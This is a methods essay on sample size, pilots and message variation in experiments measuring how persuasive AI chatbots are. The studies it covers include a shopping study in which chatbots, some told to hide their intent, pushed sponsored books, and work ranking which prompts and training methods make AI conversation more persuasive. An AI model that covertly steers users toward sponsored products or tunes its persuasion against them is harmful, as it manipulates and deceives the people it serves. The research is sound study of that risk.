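A much larger experiment can have the same problem when researchers divide its participants among many models. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote them.

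The researchers had planned for about 400 people per condition to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which matches the formula's minimum detectable effect of 9.9 points. The actual difference was 38.8 points, and even 50 people per group would have given about 99% power to detect a difference that large.

The comparison of models was much less precise because each of the five models had only about 80 people per condition. When the chatbots were told to hide their persuasive intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% with DeepSeek v3.2 to 50.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. The difference of 21.9 percentage points had a 95% interval of 6.9 to 36.8 and a P value of 0.004. After correction for all 40 comparisons between models, the P value was 0.144, and no pair of models differed significantly.

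Salvi and colleagues inferred that the current generation of frontier models, as a class, can persuade shoppers. The results partly support this, because when the chatbots could promote books without hiding their intent, every model's rate was far above the 20% expected from random choice, and the lowest was 47.6%. But the standard error for comparing two models was about 7.6 points, so the minimum detectable effect for a difference between them was about 21 points even before correction. A true difference of 10 points would have had only about a 26% chance of reaching significance.

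There is also some evidence that the models did differ. A single chi-square test of whether all five have the same rate gives a P value of about 0.02 on the published results for the chatbots that hid their intent. Combining the four chatbot conditions gives about 0.01. Nobody planned these tests in advance, and they don't identify the most persuasive model, but they make it hard to conclude that the models were equally persuasive just because pairwise comparisons found no differences.

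The same study tested whether warnings and "Sponsored" labels protect shoppers. With these in place, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. The confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues were right that labels of this kind are insufficient protection, since more than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book. But the result doesn't show that the labels are useless, because they might have removed as much as two-fifths of the chatbot's 38.8-point effect.

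### Conversation and personalisation

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) compared conversation with single messages in two experiments, one on immigration and one on political topics in schools. Each experiment divided about 1,800 Americans among six groups. In four of the groups, GPT-4 argued against the participant's view through a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn conversation with direct arguments, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their mind. The two control groups read or chatted about board games.

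The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, although Argyle and colleagues had expected the conversations to work best. In general, the treatments moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers described their design as well-powered to detect differences of 2 points or more.

With about 310 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √(2/310), or 0.225, times the standard deviation of attitude change. A minimum detectable effect of 2 points therefore requires a standard deviation of about 9 points, or about one and a half steps in total across the three seven-step attitude questions. That is plausible for people who answer the same questions twice within minutes, but if the standard deviation were 15 points, the minimum detectable effect would be 3.4 points.

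Even if the 2-point figure is right, the 95% interval for the difference between two treatments extends about 1.4 points to either side. The effect of a treatment was only 2.5 to 4 points, so conversation could have been a third to a half more persuasive than a message without the study detecting it. Argyle and colleagues acknowledged that small gains from conversation were possible, and much larger experiments later found an advantage for it. The Argyle study is still evidence that a short conversation is not several times as persuasive as a message.

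The comparison also mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of background information. GPT-4 had the participant's background information in the direct conversation but not when it wrote the generic message. Comparing the conversation with the tailored message is a fairer test of conversation.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a much-cited result on personalisation in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each combination of opponent and information had 150 debates, and the researchers did not use a statistical calculation to choose that number.

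The outcome was the odds of agreeing more with the opponent after the debate. Compared with a human opponent who had no personal information, GPT-4 with personal information raised these odds by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%), and GPT-4 without it raised them by 21.9% (95% interval −16.2% to 77.3%). The direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 measures the effect of personalisation itself. The researchers originally reported a P value of 0.04 for this comparison and stated that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the version without personal information.

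In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected that P value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* and withdrew the statement. In their corrected estimate, personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. They attributed the nonsignificant result to limited statistical power.

The interval supports that explanation. It implies a standard error of 0.217 for the log odds ratio, so the study had 80% power only if personalisation raised the odds by about 84% or more. The result is compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the odds.

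Gelman and Carlin's method shows that even a correct P value of 0.04 would have been weak evidence. Suppose personalisation added only 0.43 points, as in the 2025 conversation experiments. That would raise the odds by about 3% to 5%, depending on how well earlier attitudes predict later ones. In a study of this size, a significant estimate would have the wrong sign about a third of the time and exaggerate the effect at least tenfold on the logarithmic scale. The true effect may be larger in structured debates, but this study can't show whether it is.

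*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests that asking which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether personalisation works. Comparing kinds would take even larger samples, because the differences between them are probably smaller than the effect of personalisation itself.

### Why a pilot's estimate is a poor basis for planning

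The table shows what happens when a researcher puts the pilot's estimate into the sample-size formula and recruits the number of people it gives. In this example, the pilot had 50 people per group, the true effect is 6 points, and the researcher aims for 80% power.

| Pilot's estimate | Recommended number per group | Actual power of the main study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,570 | Nearly 100% |
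| 6 points | 390 | 80% |
| 9 points | 174 | 46% |
| 12 points | 98 | 29% |
| 15 points | 63 | 20% |

With a standard error of 6 points, all of these estimates are quite likely. Half of all pilots would overestimate the effect and lead the researcher to recruit too few people. Roughly 16% would produce estimates at or below zero, which give no useful sample size and might lead the researcher to abandon a tactic that works.

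Running the main study only if the pilot is significant makes the problem worse. A significant estimate is at least 11.8 points, so the sample-size formula gives at most about 102 people per group, when 390 are needed. The main study would have at most about 30% power, and if it found no significant effect, the researcher might wrongly blame the participants or the topic for the failure to replicate the pilot.

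Using a pilot to pick the best tactic causes a similar problem. Suppose a pilot tests eight equally persuasive tactics on 50 people each. By chance, the highest-scoring tactic will appear about 6 points better than the average of all eight. If one tactic is truly 2.3 points better than the other seven, it will score highest only about a quarter of the time, compared with one-eighth if the researcher chose at random.

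Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed effect on a broad review of earlier evidence, and often setting it below the published estimates. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so estimates from small published studies tend to be too high for the same reason as those from significant pilots.

Planning a study around the smallest effect that would matter in practice can be a mistake, because the true effect may be smaller still. Suppose a campaign cares only about differences of 5 points or more between tactics, and so recruits 565 people per group. If the true difference is 2.3 points, the study has about 25% power, and a statistically significant result will be about twice the true difference on average. The campaign could then adopt a tactic because it wrongly believes the difference is at least 5 points. Researchers who plan for the smallest important effect should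 also calculate how much a significant result would exaggerate the effect they realistically expect.

### What pilots are good for

Pilots are very good at revealing faults in the procedure. If a fault affects 5% of conversations, such as a chat window that freezes, a pilot with 100 conversations has a better than 99% chance of including at least one. Argyle and colleagues discovered that a programming error in their immigration experiment had given liberal arguments to everyone with neutral views who was assigned to a persuasive treatment, instead of choosing a side at random. This affected about 18% of participants. A pilot of 100 people would have included about 18 of them, and the error would have been obvious to anyone who checked which side each had been assigned.

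Researchers can check whether the model follows its instructions before they recruit anyone. For the 2024 experiment, two members of Hackenburg's team independently rated 200 messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The smallest models often failed, and without this check their failures would look like a lack of persuasive skill.

Small samples can also help researchers choose material. For the GPT-4 debates, Salvi and colleagues asked 60 US residents to rate 60 debate questions. They removed the 10 on which people agreed most and the 20 that were least debatable, leaving 30. They later excluded 33 debates, about 5% of the total, because participants appeared to have used AI or gave unusable answers. Researchers can use a pilot to estimate such losses roughly and recruit enough extra people, but they would need a much larger sample to tell whether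 dropout differs between groups.

A pilot estimates the standard deviation of the answers much more reliably than it estimates the effect. With 100 people in two groups and an observed standard deviation of 30, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 26 to 35. To detect a 6-point effect, the main study would need between about 300 and 530 people per group, a wide range but good enough for a budget. If the pilot measures attitudes both before and after the conversation, it also shows how much covariate adjustment is likely to help.

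Finally, a pilot can show that an outcome leaves too little room for an effect. In the shopping study, Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them cash for it. In the pilot, almost everyone took the money when the offer was $2, so a treatment that made people value their book less could hardly have changed the result. The researchers lowered the offer to $1, and about 35% then kept the book.

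## Experiments with hundreds of written messages: variation by message, model and issue

If an experiment tests only one or two messages per model or tactic, any difference it finds may come from those particular messages, so comparing models requires many messages from each. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 AI-written messages on 25,982 US adults. The paper is the published version of the 2024 experiment with written messages, and its main estimates are the same as in the preprint.

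### The experiment

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific in April and May 2024. They chose ten positions on US policy, some liberal and some conservative, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An earlier study had shown that short messages could shift opinion on these issues, so the average effect may be larger than it would be on issues chosen at random.

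Each of 24 models wrote 30 messages of about 200 words, three for each position. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest commercial models of the time. All 24 are now several generations old, so the results are historical evidence about how persuasiveness varied and do not measure what current models can do.

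Each participant received one of the ten positions at random. Of the participants, 75% received an AI-written message, 5% a human-written message and 20% no message. The AI group was split equally among four classes of model size, and each class was split equally among its models and their messages. The class of smallest models had 14 models and the two classes of largest models had two each, so the number of readers per message varied greatly.

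| Size class | Models | Messages | Readers per model | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 | 420 | 350 | 12 |
| 9 to 40 billion | 6 | 180 | 810 | 27 |
| 69 to 72 billion | 2 | 60 | 2,440 | 81 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 60 | 2,440 | 81 |

These numbers follow from the assignment probabilities. Each size class had about 25,982 × 0.75 / 4 = 4,870 readers, or 11.6 for each of 420 messages. The dropout reported in the preprint is consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that eight people, 2.17% of those assigned to the smallest model, dropped out after assignment, which implies a group of about 370.

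Everyone then answered four questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100. The sample was more liberal, Democratic and female than the US population.

### Larger models were somewhat more persuasive

A model of average size had an average effect of 5.77 points (95% confidence interval: 4.07 to 7.48). Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size added 1.26 points (95% confidence interval: 0.65 to 1.87), so making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points.

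The returns diminish because the gain depends on the ratio between two model sizes. Adding 63 billion parameters to a model with 7 billion brings 2.9 points, but adding another 63 billion brings only 0.8 more. The pattern held when the researchers left out the smallest model and when they accounted for differences between model families. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed their models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Assuming a trillion or more gave similar results.

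The researchers compared five curves to estimate how much more persuasive even larger models would be. The best-fitting curve levels off and implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which fitted slightly worse, implies a gain of perhaps 5 points, and the original logarithmic line implies 5.8.

The fit statistics overstate the evidence for the curve that levels off, because they treat nearly 20,000 readers as independent observations when the curves describe differences among only 24 models. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the other 23, the average error was 1.40 for the best-fitting curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic line. These errors are too close to show whether a hundredfold increase in size would add 1 point or 5. The experiment also tested only single messages. In conversations,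 training and prompting mattered more than size, according to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. GPT-4 scored every message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, on topic and on the assigned side. It agreed with members of the team on 96% of judgements about the 200 messages they had also rated. Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness once the analysis adjusted for the score. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language did not significantly predict persuasiveness either.

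If this score explains the advantage of larger models, further growth should add little, because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores. The preprint stated that size appeared to help only insofar as it improved the score, while the published version more cautiously calls the score a "potential mediator". Because a competent message and a brilliant one both get 3 points, the score can't show whether the largest models also benefited from better arguments.

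### How much messages, issues and models differ

The researchers first estimated each message's effect by comparing its readers with the control group for the same issue. They then fitted a random-effects model, which treats every message's true effect as a sum:

true effect = average + gain from model size + issue deviation + model deviation + message deviation

For each kind of deviation, the model estimates the heterogeneity, τ (tau), which is the standard deviation of the true effects, excluding noise from the limited number of readers.

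| Source of variation | τ in points | 95% interval | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages by the same model on the same issue | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 | 65% |
| Issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 | 30% |
| Models of the same size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 | 5% |

The shares use the squares of the τ values, because independent variances add up and standard deviations do not.

Effects varied more between messages than between models or issues. If the true effects of messages follow a normal distribution, 95% of the messages that an average model writes on an average issue have effects between about −1 and 12.5 points. About one in twenty would push readers slightly away from the position it argues for. Two randomly chosen messages by the same model on the same issue differ in effect by almost 4 points on average, which is larger than the gain from making a model ten times bigger.

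The message component also includes variation that has little to do with individual messages. The researchers worded the instruction differently for each of the three messages, and some models may have been especially good on certain issues. The analysis has no separate term for either, so it counts both as differences between messages.

The τ of 0.98 measures how much the 24 models differed after removing the effect of size, so it understates their total variation. The models ranged from 70 million parameters to an assumed 300 billion, and at 1.26 points per logarithmic unit, size alone gives them a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Combining the two gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the models varied about as much as the issues did.

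The messages had fairly small effects on views about affirmative action, and larger models were little more persuasive than smaller ones. The effects were much larger for privatising veterans' healthcare, and model size made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that people may be easier to persuade on issues that get less attention. They also pointed out that the gain from size may be proportional. If doubling a model's size always raised its effect by a tenth, the gain in points would be larger on issues where messages work better.

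The small number of issues also limits how precisely the experiment can estimate the average effect. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the noise from participants gives the average of 5.77 a standard error of about 0.47. Choosing a different ten issues would typically shift the average by about 2.32/√10 = 0.73. Even with unlimited participants, the confidence interval would shrink only from about ±1.7 points to about ±1.5, so narrowing it much further would require more issues.

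### What twelve readers can show

Judging by the published fit statistics, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points. The average answer of 12 readers therefore has a standard error of 30/√12 = 8.7 points, two and a half times the true spread between messages (τ = 3.42). The spread can still be estimated from data this noisy.

Researchers can estimate how much the messages' true effects vary because the variance of the true effects adds to the variance from noise. If all messages by the small models were equally persuasive, their estimated effects would still have a variance of about 8.7² = 75 from noise. True effects with a standard deviation (τ) of 3.42 raise this to 75 + 11.7 = 86.7. With 420 messages, researchers can measure the variance to within about 7%, so an excess of 16% is just about detectable. For the 120 messages with 81 readers each, the expected variance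 is 11.1 without true differences and 22.8 with them, which is much easier to detect. These 120 messages supply roughly 60% of the information about τ. The calculation cannot identify which messages have the large effects.

To estimate an individual message's advantage over the average, a researcher should use shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward the average of similar messages:

estimated advantage = observed advantage × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

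Here σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and n is the number of readers. Suppose a message with 12 readers scores 15 points above the average for its model and issue:

15 × 11.7 / (11.7 + 900/12) = 15 × 0.135 ≈ 2.0 points

The 95% range for the message's true advantage is about −4 to 8 points, and there is roughly a one in four chance that the message is worse than average.

| Readers per message | Multiplier | Value of an apparent 15-point advantage | Chance that the higher-scoring of two messages is truly better |
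|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.13 | 2.0 points | 62% |
| 27 | 0.26 | 3.9 points | 67% |
| 81 | 0.51 | 7.7 points | 75% |
| 300 | 0.80 | 11.9 points | 85% |

Selecting the top-scoring message makes the problem worse. Among 420 messages with 12 readers each, the top scorer would typically appear about 28 points more persuasive than the average, but its expected advantage after shrinkage is less than 4 points.

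The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed around one average, which is doubtful for the smallest models. Some of their messages were incoherent or off topic and probably persuaded nobody, while others were competent. It would be better to shrink the estimated effect of an incoherent message toward the average for other incoherent messages than toward the average for all 420.

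### Why more participants cannot replace more messages

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether storytelling persuades better than facts, and tests each tactic with m messages and N participants, each of whom reads one message. The variance of a tactic's estimated average is:

σ²/N + τ²/m

Adding participants shrinks only the first term. The second remains because the researcher has tested only a few of the many messages that could use the tactic, and these may be unusually good or bad. Both terms double for the difference between two tactics. The next table gives the standard error of this difference, in points, assuming that messages within a tactic vary as much as those in the 2024 experiment (τ = 3.42).

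| Messages per tactic | 1,000 people per tactic | 10,000 people per tactic | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With one message per tactic, an error of about 4.8 points remains however many people take part. That is more than twice the 2.3-point advantage of the information prompt over a plain instruction to persuade. A study with 1,000 people and 30 messages per tactic is about three times as precise as one with 10,000 people and one message per tactic.

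An ordinary significance test hides this because it accounts only for variation between participants. If two tactics are equally persuasive on average and each is represented by one message, a test with 100 people per message finds a significant difference about 20% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. With 1,000 people per message, this rises to 60%, and with 10,000 to 86%. Larger samples are better at detecting a real difference between the two messages, but that difference doesn't show that the tactics differ.

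Detecting a true difference of 2.3 points therefore requires enough messages as well as enough people. Even with unlimited participants, a researcher would need 35 messages per tactic for 80% power. With 5,400 people per tactic, twice the number the simple formula gives, the researcher would need about 69 messages per tactic. With only ten messages per tactic, power could not exceed about one in three, however many people took part.

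In the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The experiment used 30 messages from each model, and only about 350 people read Qwen's. By the same calculation, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 5.4 points. This is larger than the 4.7-point advantage that the logarithmic line predicts for Claude. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive, and the trend across 24 models is more informative than any single pair.

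Comparisons with human writers are similarly imprecise. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, but there were only ten of these, one per issue, with about 130 readers each. An earlier study had found them persuasive, so they were probably better than typical human writing.

Researchers can easily avoid the problem by having an AI model write a new message for every participant. The number of messages then equals the number of participants, so the variance becomes (σ² + τ²)/N. With a σ of 30 and a τ of 3.42, the experiment needs only about 1.3% more participants than it would if all messages were equally persuasive. But researchers can't check every message by hand or learn which ones work best. New messages also don't remove the uncertainty from the prompt's wording. If one storytelling prompt produces all the storytelling messages, the experiment tests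 that prompt, and another might do better.

### The debate about sampling messages

In psychology, stimuli are the messages, pictures or stories that participants respond to. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025), a post on the blog Data Colada, traces the idea that experiments should generalise to untested stimuli to a 1964 paper by Coleman and a more influential 1973 paper by Clark. Jackson and Jacobs applied the idea to persuasive messages in 1983. They wanted researchers to test several messages per treatment and to treat the differences between messages as a source of random variation, according to *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999).

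Morley proposed instead that each study test a single message and that a meta-analysis later combine the studies. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues that testing many messages in one experiment is more dependable and efficient. In principle, ten studies with one message each contain as much information about messages as one study with ten. But researchers running a single-message study are likely to mistake a difference between messages for a difference between tactics, and if journals publish mainly the studies with significant results, the meta-analysis will be biased.

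Repeating a study with the same messages doesn't solve the problem. A significant difference between one story and one list of facts may replicate with thousands of new participants simply because that story is better than that list. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends using new stimuli in replications, and often more of them. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) adds that with too few stimuli, researchers may misidentify the cause of an effect. If the only storytelling message is also the clearest one, it may succeed because of its clarity rather than its storytelling. Despite decades of such warnings, researchers still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account in their analyses, according to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

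Simonsohn disagrees with much of this tradition. He argues that researchers should choose stimuli so that any effect occurs for the reason they hypothesise, and that five to ten well-chosen ones are often more than enough. They should then look at the result for each stimulus instead of reporting only an average. He cites a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the person acted intentionally. The average over 20 pairs of scenarios supported this, but only 11 pairs individually showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a pair in which a man had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the self-harm to help him.

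Inspecting a handful of carefully matched messages can reveal that a "storytelling" effect comes entirely from one moving anecdote, but each message needs far more than 12 readers, or most of the differences between them will be noise. Comparing how well two tactics persuade on average requires many messages. When messages vary as much as they did in 2024, ten per tactic leave a standard error of at least 1.5 points.

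Careful matching can reduce the number of messages needed. If a researcher writes each argument in two versions that differ only in tactic, the quality of the underlying argument affects both versions and largely cancels out. The relevant τ is then how much the difference between versions varies across arguments, which may be much smaller than 3.42.

### How campaign advertisements compare

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) offers the best comparison for judging whether this much variation is peculiar to AI-written messages. It analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements in online surveys. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements from the 2018 and 2020 US elections on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had every experiment that met their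 criteria, regardless of its result, so publication bias could not distort the estimates.

Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service video on a topic such as texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The next table shows these results beside those for AI messages, with all effects in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Material | Outcome | Average effect | τ | τ divided by average |
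|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI messages, same model and issue | Policy attitude | 5.77 | 3.42 | 0.59 |
| Advertisements, 2018 | Vote choice | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| Advertisements, 2020, below presidential level | Vote choice | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Advertisements, 2020, presidential | Vote choice | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The text of the article gives the 2018 τ as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2026) corrects to 1.4. The advertisements had smaller effects than the AI messages, but this doesn't show that AI is more persuasive, because people change their vote less readily than their view of a policy. The relative spread is more comparable, with the standard deviation of true effects roughly half the average effect in both cases. A message or advertisement that works 50% better than average is therefore not unusual.

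Finding such an advertisement is difficult even with large samples. The 2020 presidential advertisements had about 720 viewers each. If answers still had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for party and other covariates, the multiplier in the shrinkage formula would be 0.17, and an apparent advantage of 2 points would shrink to about a third of a point. An AI message with as many readers would have a multiplier of 0.90, because the true differences between AI messages were ten times as large.

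Hewitt and colleagues also could not reliably predict which advertisements would work. Research assistants rated the advertisements' tone, emotional appeal, speaker, use of facts and many other features. In 39 comparisons across elections, only pushiness had a consistent and significant association with an advertisement's effect. Pushier advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in both sets of 2020 experiments, but this pattern did not hold for vote choice. Even the favourability finding depends on a subjective judgement, since individual raters agreed poorly on what counted as pushy. The main features together explained between 0 and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the errata (the article gives 32% as the maximum). The 39% comes from the 2020 races below presidential level, where the evidence that effects varied at all was weakest.

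A study of the 2016 presidential election seems to show the opposite. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people over 29 weeks of the campaign, comparing 49 campaign advertisements with one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by a non-significant 0.7 percentage points. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The researchers concluded that the small average does not hide large effects in particular circumstances.

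Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) acknowledged that their tests did not show that all advertisements were equally effective. The P values for the hypothesis of equal effects were 0.09 for favourability and 0.07 for vote choice. For a further test that also compared groups of voters, the article gives a P value of 0.96 for vote choice, which looks like strong support for uniformity. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects it to 0.096. The estimated τ for vote choice was 2 percentage points, almost three times the average effect. This estimate is imprecise because most weekly experiments had only 1,000 participants, but it doesn't suggest that advertisements are interchangeable.

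The 2016 data also show how publication bias could make effects appear to differ widely. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the significant results for favourability, readers would have seen one large negative effect in May, two negative effects in October and one large positive effect near the end of the campaign. Theorists might then have explained these four results by the content or timing of the advertisements, although most of the variation in the full set was noise.

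Both teams describe the variation as small, but they draw different conclusions. Coppock and colleagues emphasise that no kind of advertisement had a large effect, and advise caution about expensive efforts to tailor advertisements to particular audiences. Hewitt and colleagues emphasise that choosing a better advertisement costs little compared with showing it to millions of people. In their simulation, a Senate campaign with a media budget of $5 million gains about 15,000 votes by spending part of that budget on testing. This assumes that when people see advertisements outside a survey, the differences between them shrink in proportion to the average effect.

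These conclusions are compatible, because a difference too small to matter for one person can still matter across a large electorate. The case for testing is stronger for AI-written messages, because the absolute differences between them are larger and new ones cost almost nothing to produce. Suppose a campaign has an AI write ten messages on one issue, shows each to 81 people and uses the one with the highest score. With a τ of 3.42, the chosen message will be about 3.8 points more persuasive than the average of the ten. With 12 readers per message, the expected gain is 1.9 points, although the campaign will usually fail to pick the best message.

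## Experiments with tens of thousands of conversations: differences between tactics

When an AI talks with each participant separately, no two people receive the same text. Thousands of different conversations represent each tactic, so the result doesn't depend on a few good or bad messages. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design in their three 2025 experiments, which included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations and together formed the largest study of AI persuasion at the time.

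### Three experiments on 707 issues

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to January 2025 | March to April 2025 | April to May 2025 |
| Participants with a final answer | 29,560 | 27,605 | 19,812 |
| Persuasive conversations | 47,800 | 26,200 | 17,800 |
| Share in the control group | 20% (first chat), 10% (second chat) | 5% | 5% |
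| Main purpose | Compare model sizes and collect training data | Test training for persuasion | Compare commercial models |

In the first experiment, people had two conversations on different policies. The first conversation covered one of ten issues, and every other conversation in the three experiments covered one of 697. To build the longer list, the researchers filtered topics from the polling company YouGov, had GPT-4o write further policy positions in 15 areas such as housing and defence, and removed unclear or unsuitable ones by hand. If persuasive effects vary between issues as much as they did for written messages, using 697 issues instead of ten reduces the error due to the choice of issues from about 0.7 points to about 0.1.

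The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Most conversations used one of eight prompts, chosen at random with equal probability. Six prompts each called for a single tactic, such as presenting facts, storytelling or deep canvassing. Another described all six tactics and let the model choose. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

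The control groups in the second and third experiments were small because most of the planned comparisons were between AI groups. In the third, about 1,050 people chatted with GPT-4o about neutral topics. The published standard errors imply that the gap between their final answers and those predicted from their earlier answers had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points, compared with about 16 in the persuasion groups. The control group's average therefore had a standard error of about 0.3 points. Chance error in that average could have raised or lowered every model's estimated effect by about half a point, but the shift would be the same for each model and so would not change their ranking.

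Dropout is a bigger concern when comparing models than when comparing tactics. Within each round of conversations, dropout rates for the eight prompts differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But in the first chat, 10.6% of people assigned to the smallest model left before giving a final answer, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In the second experiment, 4.9% left in the GPT-4.5 group and 1.5% in the control group. If the missing people had kept their original opinions, GPT-4.5's effect would fall from 11.4 to 11.0 points. Even if they had all moved 20 points in the opposite direction, the effect would still be about 10 points.

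### 76,977 participations by 42,357 people

The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 42,357 different Prolific accounts, each used to take part an average of 1.8 times.

Repeated participation does not necessarily make a comparison of tactics less precise. If each person contributes m conversations, the variance of the estimated difference is larger than it would be with independent people by a factor of:

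1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the correlation between the tactics that the same person receives on different occasions, and r₂ is the correlation between that person's answers after adjustment for earlier attitudes. If people had kept the same tactic throughout, r₁ would be 1 and, with an m of 1.8 and an r₂ of 0.3, the variance would be 24% larger. But the computer drew a new tactic each time, so r₁ was about zero and the factor was about 1. The sample size for comparing tactics is therefore close to the number of conversations, but the number to use for judging how varied the participants were is 42,357.

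Assuming nobody entered the same experiment twice, 73% of participations in the second and third experiments (34,620 of 47,417) came from people who had taken part in an earlier one. These people had already read a debrief explaining that the AI was trying to persuade them.

This experience doesn't seem to have made them harder to persuade. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average effect of 8.4 points in the first experiment, 8.5 in the second and 8.6 in the third. But the issues also changed after the first chat, and people who enjoyed talking with an AI may have been more likely to return, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

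### The effects in order of size

Calculating how many people each finding required depends on the standard deviation of final answers after adjusting for earlier attitudes. The earlier rough estimate of 17.5 points is slightly too high, because about 12,400 conversations did not use a prompt drawn at random from the eight. The remaining 79,400 give an estimate of about 16 points.

The last column of the table uses this figure in the sample-size formula for 80% power. Without adjustment and with a standard deviation of 30, each comparison would need about 3.5 times as many people.

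| Comparison | Effect in points | 95% interval | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average persuasive conversation over control | 9.4 | About 9.1 to 9.7 | 45 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 over a message by GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 | 310 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 over GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 | 330 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o over a message by GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 | 460 |
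| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 | 750 |
| Information prompt over basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 | 770 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | 1,600 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 | 10,000 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 | 22,000 |

The interval in the first row is estimated from the group sizes, and the others come from the published results. Detecting the effect of personalisation takes almost 500 times as many people as detecting that conversations persuade at all.

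**Conversation and messages.** In both comparisons, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues were too small to rule out an advantage of this size. But the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained much more argument than a short message, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the exchange itself and how much from the extra time and content.

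The computer assigned the two versions of GPT-4o at random, so the difference of 3.50 points is a causal effect of using the newer version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. This is plausible, since the two versions are thought to be equally large, but OpenAI's training methods are not public and the experiment could not vary those methods separately.

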